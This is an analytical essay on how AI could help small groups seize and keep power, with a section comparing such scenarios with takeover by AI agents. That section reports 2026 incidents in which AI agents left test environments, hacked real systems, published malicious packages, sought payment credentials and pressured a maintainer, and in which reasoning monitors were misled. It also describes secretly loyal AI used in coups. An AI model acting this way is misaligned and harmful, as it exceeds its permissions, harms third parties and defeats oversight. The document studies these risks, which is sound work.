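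Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. The cameras also failed to prevent an uprising in January 2026, when millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people. This depended on having enough armed men who were willing to shoot protesters.

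China may also be a poor guide to other countries. Carrozza and colleagues point out that it spent decades building networks of neighbourhood committees and local officials before adding digital tools. They think AI poses a greater danger in countries that are still becoming authoritarian, because governments there can now buy ready-made systems. Those governments might use the systems to weaken the opposition before they have secured power, but the studies of China can't show how often that would succeed.

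## How a small group could hold control for good

Iran's rulers survived the uprising of January 2026 because enough armed men obeyed them. Too few obeyed Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, in December 1989. Milan Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, describes how a rally of about 100,000 people that Ceaușescu's government had called turned against him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and after a brief military trial a firing squad shot him and his wife.

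Every ruler relies on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. To rule permanently, a small group would have to keep these people cooperating or stop needing them.

### Whose support a ruler needs

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed selectorate theory to make this dependence precise. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. Both are large in a democracy and small in a monarchy, while a one-party state has a large selectorate and a small coalition. A ruler who needs only a few hundred supporters can pay them, but one who needs millions has to offer things that benefit nearly everyone, such as roads and safe streets.

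A ruler can also pay his supporters less if they are easy to replace, because a supporter who helps a rival into power may not get a place in the rival's coalition. Suppose a government has $1 billion a year to share out, and a challenger would divide all of it equally among a randomly picked coalition. If S people could serve in a coalition and a ruler needs W of them, a defector has a W/S chance of receiving $1 billion/W. Her average payoff is $1 billion/S, so the ruler has to pay each supporter at least that much. If he pays the minimum, he keeps 1 − W/S of the total.

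| | People who could serve (S) | Supporters needed (W) | Payment to each | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $1,000 | $900 million |
| After automation, supporters easy to replace | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $999 million |
| After automation, supporters hard to replace | 20 | 10 | $50 million | $500 million |

In the second row, machines have replaced 99% of the soldiers and officials whose support the ruler needed, and he keeps almost everything. In the third row, he needs only ten engineers, but just 20 people understand the machines, so the engineers can demand half the money. Shrinking the coalition therefore helps a ruler only if he can easily replace the people he still needs.

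Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, agree that the people a dictator relies on are central, but object to classifying governments by the size of this group alone. A military junta and a strongman might have coalitions of the same relative size, yet the junta's officers can restrain their leader and the strongman's officers can't. They also point out that the theory can't explain why regimes change, because it treats the sizes of the two groups as fixed. Automation could change those sizes.

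### How long dictatorships last

Geddes and colleagues recorded 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They counted a regime as continuing if a dictator fell but the same group kept power under the same basic rules. Dictators lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. About 13% of military regimes ended each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies.

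Dictatorships seem to be lasting longer. Democracy Digest reports an estimate by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. The increase coincides with the spread of digital technology, but also with the years after the Cold War, when the superpowers stopped propping up their own client governments and undermining each other's. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, counts 92 autocracies in its latest report and finds that democracy has fallen back to its 1978 level, according to Fortune (2026).

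Longer records suggest that a period with few regime breakdowns can end suddenly. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. Between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down each year in the decades before the First World War, but about 20% did in 1848, and nearly as many did in the years just after each world war.

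Lock-in, a situation that the people living under it can no longer realistically reverse, would take far more durability than any of this. At a steady 2% risk a year, a regime has a 13% chance of lasting a century (0.98 to the power of 100) and about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of 0.07%, about a twenty-ninth of the monarchies' rate. But the risk may not stay steady, since a ruler who has eliminated his rivals may be much safer than he was in his first year.

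People can also stay unfree after a dictator's regime falls. More than half of the autocratic breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy. A country could therefore spend centuries under dictators even if none of them made his own rule permanent.

### The ways dictatorships end

Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths, lawful handovers and cases where it was unclear how the dictator left. Insiders, such as ministers and army officers, removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

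To prevent elite defection, which accounts for two thirds of these cases, AI would have to do the insiders' jobs or watch them too closely for them to plot. Watching them is easier because there are few of them. Stalin dominated his inner circle without computers. Svolik explains how a dictator can gain such dominance in stages. His allies can deter him only by threatening to overthrow him, but they can't be sure that a rebellion would succeed, so they may tolerate each small grab for power until they are too weak to resist. Replacing one battalion of guards with machines could look like another small grab. But generals who foresaw losing all their troops this way would have good reason to rebel before it happened. AI is therefore most likely to help a ruler who already dominates his allies.

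Revolts topple dictators less often than pictures of crowds in city squares suggest. Bryan Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated how far the threat of revolution disciplines dictators. But Democracy Digest describes mass protest as the most significant threat to the typical authoritarian regime today. To remove that threat, AI would have to identify organisers and supply force that cannot refuse orders. Surveillance already deters some protest in China, and Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, describe Russian state-backed groups that use automated monitoring to suppress opposition posts, often within minutes. But clearing a square still takes soldiers, who can refuse orders. Machines that could hold a city against its inhabitants are conceivable,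 but no government has them yet.

Dictatorships usually survive when a dictator dies in office. A researcher told Meduza (2023), a Russian news outlet, that leaders who have held personal power for 20 years are most likely to leave office by dying, and that about 80% of such regimes survive the death. Kendall-Taylor, in *When Dictators Die*, likewise found that a death in office, unlike most changes of leader, doesn't create an opening for regime change. But the risk adds up over time, and a regime with an 80% chance of surviving each succession has only an 11% chance of surviving ten in a row. To prevent this, AI would have to choose reliable heirs, keep one leader alive indefinitely, or take over as the guardian of his wishes. All three are speculative, though screening heirs by reading everything they write is much less so than the others.

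Economic failure weakens regimes of all kinds. Djuve and colleagues found that low incomes and slow or negative growth predict breakdown, and that poverty is strongly linked to breakdown through popular uprisings. To prevent this, AI would have to keep enough wealth flowing to the people the ruler relies on, whatever happened to everyone else. This is fairly plausible if automated industry pays for the government, because strikes and emigration would then do it little harm. But a ruler whose wealth came from a few data centres would be very vulnerable to sabotage or a cut in his supply of chips.

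Outside pressure ended the Nazi regime, which had no serious opposition at home. To protect a dictatorship from this, AI would have to deter invasion, as nuclear weapons already do for some. Protecting it from sanctions, smuggled information and the example of better-run countries would be much harder. A ruler could escape all of them only by controlling or outlasting every free country.

### Stable totalitarianism

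Caplan considers this last possibility the most dangerous. His chapter "The totalitarian threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), is about governments that try to remake human behaviour, such as those of Stalin and Mao, and not about ordinary dictatorships. His argument runs as follows:

1. Totalitarian governments were secure as long as their leaders stayed committed, even while millions of people starved.
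2. They softened or collapsed when new leaders, such as Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and Gorbachev, were no longer willing to pay the price in lives and wealth.
3. Those at the top lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.
4. A government can shut out the rest of the world, but then it stagnates and its rivals eventually overwhelm it.
5. (Conclusion) Totalitarianism would be much more stable if technology could guarantee loyal successors, or if there were no free countries left.

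This conflicts less with the figures on dictators' deaths than it seems to. Deng took over after Mao died and changed the lives of hundreds of millions of people, but a count of fallen regimes would miss that change because the Communist Party stayed in power. Premise 1 is harder to reconcile with the finding that weak economies predict breakdown. Caplan's regimes may have been exceptions, and he admits that there are very few cases. He treats the collapses across the Soviet bloc as a single observation because they were so closely connected.

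He doesn't think better surveillance of the public would add much. After Stalin, he writes, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real danger to the system came from secret sceptics inside the party. He expected brain scans or genetic testing to expose them. Software that reads officials' messages might expose some of them, but ambitious officials are practised at hiding their doubts, and Gorbachev's colleagues had known him for years and still appointed him.

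AI could also replace a human successor, since software doesn't grow old. A founder could order an AI system to enforce his principles after his death. The system would have to keep the same goals through repairs, upgrades and circumstances the founder never imagined, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall and raises it to 25% if it falls to one, so his estimate depends heavily on world government. These numbers are guesses, as he more or less says himself. *Why Orwell would hate AI*, a newsletter from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at much less than 1%.

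A less ambitious dictatorship might last more easily. Caplan observes that authoritarian governments, which don't try to remake their subjects, often provide reasonable prosperity and can let people see the outside world without losing their loyalty. The rich population with unresponsive institutions could live under such a government.

Ngo's critique of Christiano also connects this danger with inequality. He doubts that a wide gap between rich and poor would be enough to lock in bad values, because past reforms owed more to moral concern than to the victims' bargaining power. If AI makes nearly everyone richer and the poor keep their political power, they can still vote for redistribution. But inequality makes it easier to subvert a political system, and inequality between countries makes it easier for an authoritarian country to dominate the others. A small group with overwhelmingly powerful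 AI might then hold power indefinitely. The more work it gave to AI, the smaller the group could be, and in Ngo's extreme case it is a single immortal dictator.

The argument depends on the poor keeping their political power while their work loses its value. But Kulveit and colleagues think political power declines along with the value of work. If they are right, inequality is more dangerous than Ngo allows, though still mainly because of its effect on politics.

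### Taking power with AI

A group has to gain control before it can keep it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed helpers, and the paper identifies three ways to do without most of them.

The first route is open loyalty to a leader. A head of government or a military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. This requires AI that can do their work, and institutions that let one person decide whom it obeys. The second route is secret loyalty. Someone at an AI developer builds a hidden allegiance into its systems, and governments adopt them without discovering it. This requires that a few insiders can alter the systems unnoticed and that outside tests miss the changes. The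 third route is exclusive access. Only a few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or designing weapons. This requires that one project has a long lead and that very few people inside it control how the AI is used.

The first route is closest to existing politics, because many elected leaders have already tried to fill armies and ministries with loyalists. It also leaves the most time to object, since a legislature can see the army buying robots. Secret loyalty would give no such warning, but it would have to survive every test, update and change of staff until the conspirators used it, and a single engineer could expose it.

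Barez and colleagues argue that constitutional checks already restrain AI surveillance poorly in countries usually considered democratic. Security agencies often get exemptions, and companies can invoke trade secrets when legislators ask how a system works. The same exemptions would make it harder to find out whom a military AI system obeys, though none of this shows that any democracy is close to a coup.

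A company might reach a similar position without breaking any law. Suppose one firm's AI is so much better than its rivals' that the firm wins the contracts to run tax collection, hospitals and military logistics. It lobbies openly for rules that suit it, and legislators agree because they can't run the services without it. Elections continue, but whoever wins has to work with the same firm. If its founder holds most of the voting shares, other shareholders can't remove him either.

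No single event in this story would be a coup, so there would be no obvious moment to resist. Unlike a dictator with an army, the company relies on courts and police to enforce its ownership of its data centres, and a legislature can tax it, break it up or take it over. The arrangement becomes lock-in only if legislators can no longer use those powers, either because the state would stop working without the company or because the company has too much influence over who gets elected. A government that buys from several suppliers is much less likely to become that dependent on one company.

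### Dystopias wanted by nobody, by a few or by many

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), sorts permanent dystopias by how many people want them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world they have, but people can't coordinate to change it. One of his examples is population growth that leaves everyone with barely enough to live on. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have, although it is far worse than it could be, for instance because they never recognise some great injustice.

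The complexity route leads to the first kind. The manager who has to let machines make her decisions may dislike the result as much as her staff do, and her rivals may too. The surveillance route leads to the second kind. Kaczynski's soft-hearted elite, who give everyone a wholesome hobby and "treat" the dissatisfied, start with the second kind and try to turn it into the third.

If persuasion worked well enough, a ruler could keep control without drugs or genetic engineering, and with far fewer guards. Dictators have already moved some way toward persuasion. Carnegie Corporation of New York describes a change from twentieth-century "dictators of fear", who relied on intimidation, to dictators who rely more on spin.

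The record of totalitarian governments gives reason to doubt that persuasion could replace force. They controlled the means of communication and, as Caplan describes, often promised to end their brutality once they had purified people's hearts and minds. But their methods usually alienated the people they ruled, and the brutality continued as a normal part of life.

A future ruler might persuade more people than past rulers did, because AI could fit its arguments to each person and answer objections, which a newspaper or a radio station can't do. But he would sometimes have to persuade people to accept hunger or the arrest of a brother, and they might well know that the AI served him. Even if he persuaded nearly everyone, he would still need some force against the rest, though much less of it.

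### Rivals, splits and trust

A group that uses AI to rule will probably face others who have AI too. In a footnote to his chapter, Caplan doubts Bostrom's suggestion that the first country to achieve a breakthrough in AI might subjugate the rest, because he thinks modern communications make it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly for long enough. This is a strong objection to sudden world conquest, but it is weaker against a dictator who wants only to keep his own country, because his subjects may have much worse AI than he does and foreign governments may not care to help them. Rivals also need to include some free countries if they are to protect freedom. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three totalitarian states help one another stay in power by fighting.

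Small ruling groups can also split. Svolik argues that no independent authority can enforce bargains between dictators and their allies, and that any of them may resort to violence. A group of five would have the same problem as a group of 5,000, and each member would control more. The five could use AI to monitor one another, much as committees with fixed rules now help some dictators and their allies check that nobody is grabbing power, but they would have to trust whoever ran the monitoring. If one of them defeats the rest, the splits may end, leaving a single ruler with no settled succession. The survivors of a fight may be no kinder to the public, which may have nothing left to bargain with.

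The ruler also has to trust the machines that replaced his staff. A general who plans a coup has to recruit other people, any of whom may talk, but an AI system may give no sign that it is loyal to the engineer who trained it or that it has goals nobody intended. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of ousted leaders of personal dictatorships faced exile, prison or death, so misplaced trust could be fatal. He could hire experts to inspect the systems, but he would then depend on them, as the ruler in the third row of the table depends on his ten engineers. Using AI to inspect the systems would avoid this only if he could trust the inspecting AI.

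## How these scenarios compare with takeover by AI agents

Takeover by AI agents differs from both of Kaczynski's routes because it requires the machines to act against the wishes of the people who run them. But a ruler who runs a country through AI could also lose control of the country to the AI.

### The argument for agent takeover

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers build AI agents that plan and act better than people at almost everything.
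2. Nobody knows how to make such agents reliably obey, or reliably care about what people want.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the agent off.
4. Agents whose goals conflict with people's will therefore try to gain power, and will hide this until they are strong enough.
5. People give the agents enough access to computers, money and machinery for an attempt to succeed.
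6. (Conclusion) AI agents take control, and people can't get it back.

In support of premise 2, Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* points to psychopaths who know how they are supposed to behave, and can behave that way when it suits them, but don't care. Training teaches an AI system which answers people approve of, but doesn't guarantee that the system values what they value. For premise 3, it compares AI systems to companies, which may want only profit but still acquire political influence and keep secrets to get it.

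Premise 3 is only a tendency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that whether a capable system seeks power or resists correction depends on the system and the constraints around it. Premise 5 also matters more than it may seem to, because a system that proves theorems brilliantly but can only print them has very few ways to take over.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2026, AI agents acted against real outside systems while developers and governments were testing them. In the most prominent case, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating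 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases involving Claude.

Anthropic later found a fourth case and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, but found nothing else as serious. All four cases happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

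In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python programs. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.

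Anthropic first thought that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, but withdrew this explanation in a fuller assessment that September. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue and had pursued its task recklessly. They found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

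Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it to do so. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it kept going.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident during a cyber test in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test was deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the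 agents came from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, did not settle how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

These incidents support premises 2 and 3 better than premise 4. One model tried to buy a phone number to finish a task, which is a small example of seeking resources for a goal, and it did so against any sensible reading of its operators' wishes. But nobody found a model hiding a long-term plan to gain power, though that finding deserves some caution. Anthropic was investigating its own products, although it has also given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have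 inferred Claude's beliefs from its statements, and the same difficulty applies to ruling out hidden goals. Its finding about coordination covers only its own cases, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the older Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show how they would behave if the surroundings were real.

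### Christiano's warning and the sceptics

Christiano's 2019 scenario was mostly a slow decline, but by November 2026 he was warning of something much faster. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant a world in which AI systems are in control, and a president who wanted to stop them would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thinks the chance of a takeover is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

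In an interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that developers will have superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if they don't slow down. He expects developers to lose control at some point during such rapid progress. He thinks pausing would be risky for them because somebody might steal their systems or methods, and that they might not notice the trouble in time.

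Taken loosely, the two figures imply about a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives that soon (0.10 divided by 0.33). Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could accept that 30% and still worry little about next year. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and AI safety at a US government institute, but these figures are his judgements, not the output of a tested model.

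Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more sceptical. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, which he wrote before the disclosures of late July 2026, he accepts that models lie, cheat and disobey. But he calls this "bounded misalignment", because the failures still relate to the task. A model told to do X may do it badly or break rules to get it done, but it doesn't generally pretend to do X while pursuing an unrelated goal, Z. If he is right, people can use one AI to monitor another without worrying that both are working towards Z.

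The Claude incidents mostly fit this description, since the models never strayed from their exercises. They also show that a monitor can fail without colluding. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's talk of a simulation misled them too. The takeover argument also doesn't require an unrelated goal, since Premise 3 applies to the assigned task as well if an agent pursues it ruthlessly enough.

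Barak doesn't rule out takeover. He thinks that as AI helps to build its successors, misalignment will either grow or shrink, and he is optimistic that enough work can make it shrink. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider AI a normal technology, disagree more broadly with people who fear takeover. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and then exceed any limit that sceptics now rely on. The 2026 incidents can't settle that dispute, because it concerns systems nobody has built yet.

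### The three scenarios side by side

| | Complexity | Rule through surveillance | Agent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends up in control | Perhaps nobody | A small group | AI agents |
| Must AI disobey? | No | No | Yes, at least its operators' intentions |
| Speed | Years or decades | Days for a coup, decades for a gradual change | Disputed: from days to years |
| Warning signs | Many, but they look like progress | New powers, purges and arrests, unless plotters hide their plans | Misbehaviour in tests, unless agents hide it |
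| Reversibility | Good at first, then worse as dependence grows | Possible while the ruler needs other people | Very poor |
| Who could stop it | Governments and firms acting together | Soldiers, officials, courts, voters, other countries | Developers and governments, mostly beforehand |
| Severity | From inconvenience to extinction | From lost freedom to mass killing | From lost self-government to extinction |

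The suggestion that nobody is in charge is open to challenge. Kaczynski thought the machines would be in effective control, and Lazar would tell people to look harder for an owner. But a machine can make every decision in a firm without choosing what the firm has to do to survive. If competition determines that, neither the owner nor the machine is really in charge.

The entry on disobedience depends on what counts as obeying. In a well-known thought experiment, people tell an AI system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory. The system has followed its instructions exactly, but this still counts as agent takeover because nobody intended the result.

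Barak compares the speed of AI takeover in two stories. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a single AI system escapes and releases a virus so that desperate people will give it more computing power. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, each generation of AI helps build the next until one deceives its makers. Barak finds *AI 2027* more realistic because it needs no sudden leap in ability. That scenario would also leave more time for warning signs, although Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave.

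Agent takeover is hard to reverse almost by definition. If soldiers could unplug the agents, the agents would not be in control in Christiano's sense. A failed attempt, by contrast, might frighten governments into acting. Rule through surveillance is easier to reverse, at least until machines replace the people a ruler depends on.

The scenarios overlap in severity because how bad each would be depends on what the winners want. Christiano thinks many people would probably die during an AI takeover or soon after it, but that even without deaths it would end human self-determination. If the agents treated people kindly, people would be in much the same position as the slave with a kind master. A cruel dictatorship could be worse than that, and someone who thinks permanent terror is worse than death might consider it worse than extinction.

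### Whether technology is already out of control

On one view, the complexity column describes the present. Heystee, following Ellul, calls something out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and people have no obvious way to realign it with them. Heystee argues that this is already true of technological society, because it pursues efficiency rather than any end people have chosen. On this view, people who fear a rogue AI are wrong to look for a particular machine that might misbehave, to assume that people can still steer technology, and to place the danger in the future.

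Heystee doesn't call technology "rogue", because a rogue machine would openly frustrate people. Technological society instead trains them to want what it provides, and pushes anyone who chooses an inefficient life to the margins. Nobody could switch it off, since it isn't a machine and most people willingly take part in it.

The usual reply is that people can still reverse present systems. Australia ended Robodebt, and Dutch cities took street space back from cars. Heystee concedes in a footnote that Ellul thought enough individuals taking a stand could change society's direction. People may also participate less willingly than the argument requires. Barak observes that fear or dislike of AI is one of the few issues that unite American voters of both parties.

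Heystee could answer that these reversals only replace one efficient method with another, since traffic engineers plan cycle lanes too. That is a fair point about what modern societies value, but it doesn't show that people can't reverse course. It also stretches "out of control" to cover both a country whose voters can close a government programme and a world whose people can't stop anything.

### Changing one assumption at a time

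If every AI system did exactly what its operators intended, AI agents couldn't take over, because that requires agents with unintended goals. But rule through surveillance would become easier. Barak imagines a government that sends AI tax inspectors after its political opponents. Human inspectors might leak the plan or resign, but obedient software wouldn't. A ruler would also no longer have to fear that the AI systems were secretly loyal to someone else.

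Perfectly obedient AI would help somewhat with complexity. A manager could ask her AI what it was doing and get an honest answer, and Christiano's police force would not hide its failures unless somebody wanted it to. But if the manager told her AI to stop, her firm would still fall behind its rivals. It is also uncertain how obedient systems with different masters would interact. *Keep The Future Human* argues that a country close to having powerful, controllable AI would so alarm its rivals that they might attack first.

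If control of AI is spread widely, so that no group has much better systems than everyone else, a would-be dictator would face opponents with AI of their own, who could expose his plans and defend their networks. This would make it harder to rule through surveillance, though a government could still have the only army. Spreading control does much less to prevent loss of freedom through complexity. Critch's production web scenario involves many companies, and more competitors could mean more pressure to automate.

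Having many AI developers could make agent takeover more or less likely. If each developer had a 1% chance per year of releasing an agent that tried to seize power, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be 1% with one developer and 39% with 50 independent developers (1 − 0.99^50). But an attempt is more likely to fail if thousands of other capable systems are defending people. Barak thinks defenders will usually win if they have far more computing power than attackers. That assumes the defending systems are trustworthy, and systems built on the same flawed model might all fail together.

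Finally, suppose that nobody seeks power. This rules out the coup and the deliberate dictatorship, but some of what makes them possible could remain. Officials who only want to catch murderers might still build a network that records everyone, and Pettit would say that it dominates people if nobody can check its use. The complexity route is almost unaffected, since it doesn't depend on anyone seeking power. Agent takeover also remains possible unless the assumption covers agents as well as people, since an agent can seek resources without anyone wanting it to, as Mythos 5 did when it went looking for money.

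If all three assumptions held, complexity would be the only serious threat left. Even then, well-meaning people with obedient machines would have an unusually good chance of agreeing to slow down. Their success would depend on whether competitors could trust one another to keep the agreement.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh sorts the dangers by how they unfold. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, until a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Loss of freedom through complexity is accumulative, while takeover by AI agents is usually decisive. Rule through surveillance can be either, since a coup takes days but the erosion of checks on a government may take decades.

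*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) also separates how a disaster starts from how it ends. It considers three endings: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that survivors can never repair, and permanent disempowerment. An obedient AI could contribute to any of them, for instance by giving more power to a few people who control it. Evidence of serious harm isn't enough to predict one of these endings without an explanation of why people couldn't recover.

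The total probability then has two parts:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery after it) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

"Recovery" here includes avoiding permanent loss in the first place. To take invented numbers, if the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of not recovering from one is 20%, the chance of permanent loss through catastrophe is 2%. A further 3% chance of slipping into permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe raises the total to 5%, so counting only dramatic disasters would miss more than half of the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers no estimates of its own.

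Barak groups bad outcomes into five families that can overlap: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power among a few people, a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" with no single cause. He guesses that if AI turns out very badly, it will be in this last way. In his example, job losses cause a backlash that slows the building of data centres, and companies save their scarce computing power for their richest customers. After a terrorist attack that used AI, the American government restricts new models to AI laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

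### Surveys and estimates

Older surveys asked about several of these dangers, but in different ways. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of them how likely it was that humans' inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. Another version asked about future AI advances in general, without mentioning control. Its median answer was 5%, even though it covers more outcomes. The survey also asked how much concern people should have about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, but not how likely this was. More than half of the researchers answered "substantial" or "extreme".

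In mid-2022, Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* asked experts a question closer to the complexity route: whether designers of AI systems would, by 2035, let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that affect their lives. Of the 540 who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes. They were not a representative sample, and they answered before ChatGPT's release. One of them, the media analyst Tom Wolzein, said that a person with the final say can still decide wrongly if AI prepared all the information.

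Recent estimates come mostly from individuals. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, but he gives no figure. Caplan's estimate for totalitarianism is from 2008.

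| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | 3 years | About 50% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment because people can't control AI | No limit | 10% (median) |
| Caplan, 2008 | A totalitarian world government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Begins within 1,000 years | 5% |

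Spread evenly over time, these risks would be about 21% a year for Christiano, 1% for Hubinger and 0.005% for Caplan. The estimates aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that takeover is thousands of times likelier than dictatorship. Caplan estimated the risk of a worldwide dictatorship lasting a millennium, which excludes a dictator who permanently rules one country. Christiano's figure assumes that nobody slows development down, and his takeover need not kill anyone, whereas Hubinger's figure is for extinction. Caplan also wrote long before language models could read a whole country's messages.

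### Whether the scenarios are rivals

The probabilities also can't simply be added, because one scenario can lead to another. If two scenarios each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 20% if they exclude each other, but only 10% if they always occur together. A small group that really controls its AI has avoided takeover by AI agents, so those two scenarios exclude each other at any one time, but control can later change hands. Keep The Future Human predicts a mixture, in which people hand over some decisions because AI makes them well, and uncontrolled systems take other kinds of power for themselves.

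A police ministry might use AI agents to read everyone's messages because it could never hire enough people to do so. At first, its leaders would decide whom to arrest, and they would rule through surveillance. Later, the agents might flag so many people, for such complicated reasons, that officials would approve the arrests without understanding them. The agents would then decide in practice who goes to prison, even though they had never disobeyed an order. If they also had goals that nobody intended, they could flag the engineers who might find out, and they could control the population through the system the ministry had already given them.

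## Remedies that reduce one danger and increase another

Many proposals for making advanced technology safer protect people from one danger by giving somebody a power that creates another. For example, a police ministry might have a good reason to read everyone's messages, such as finding someone who is building a weapon that could kill millions.

### Surveillance as protection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and a technology can't be uninvented. Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it was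 luck that real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

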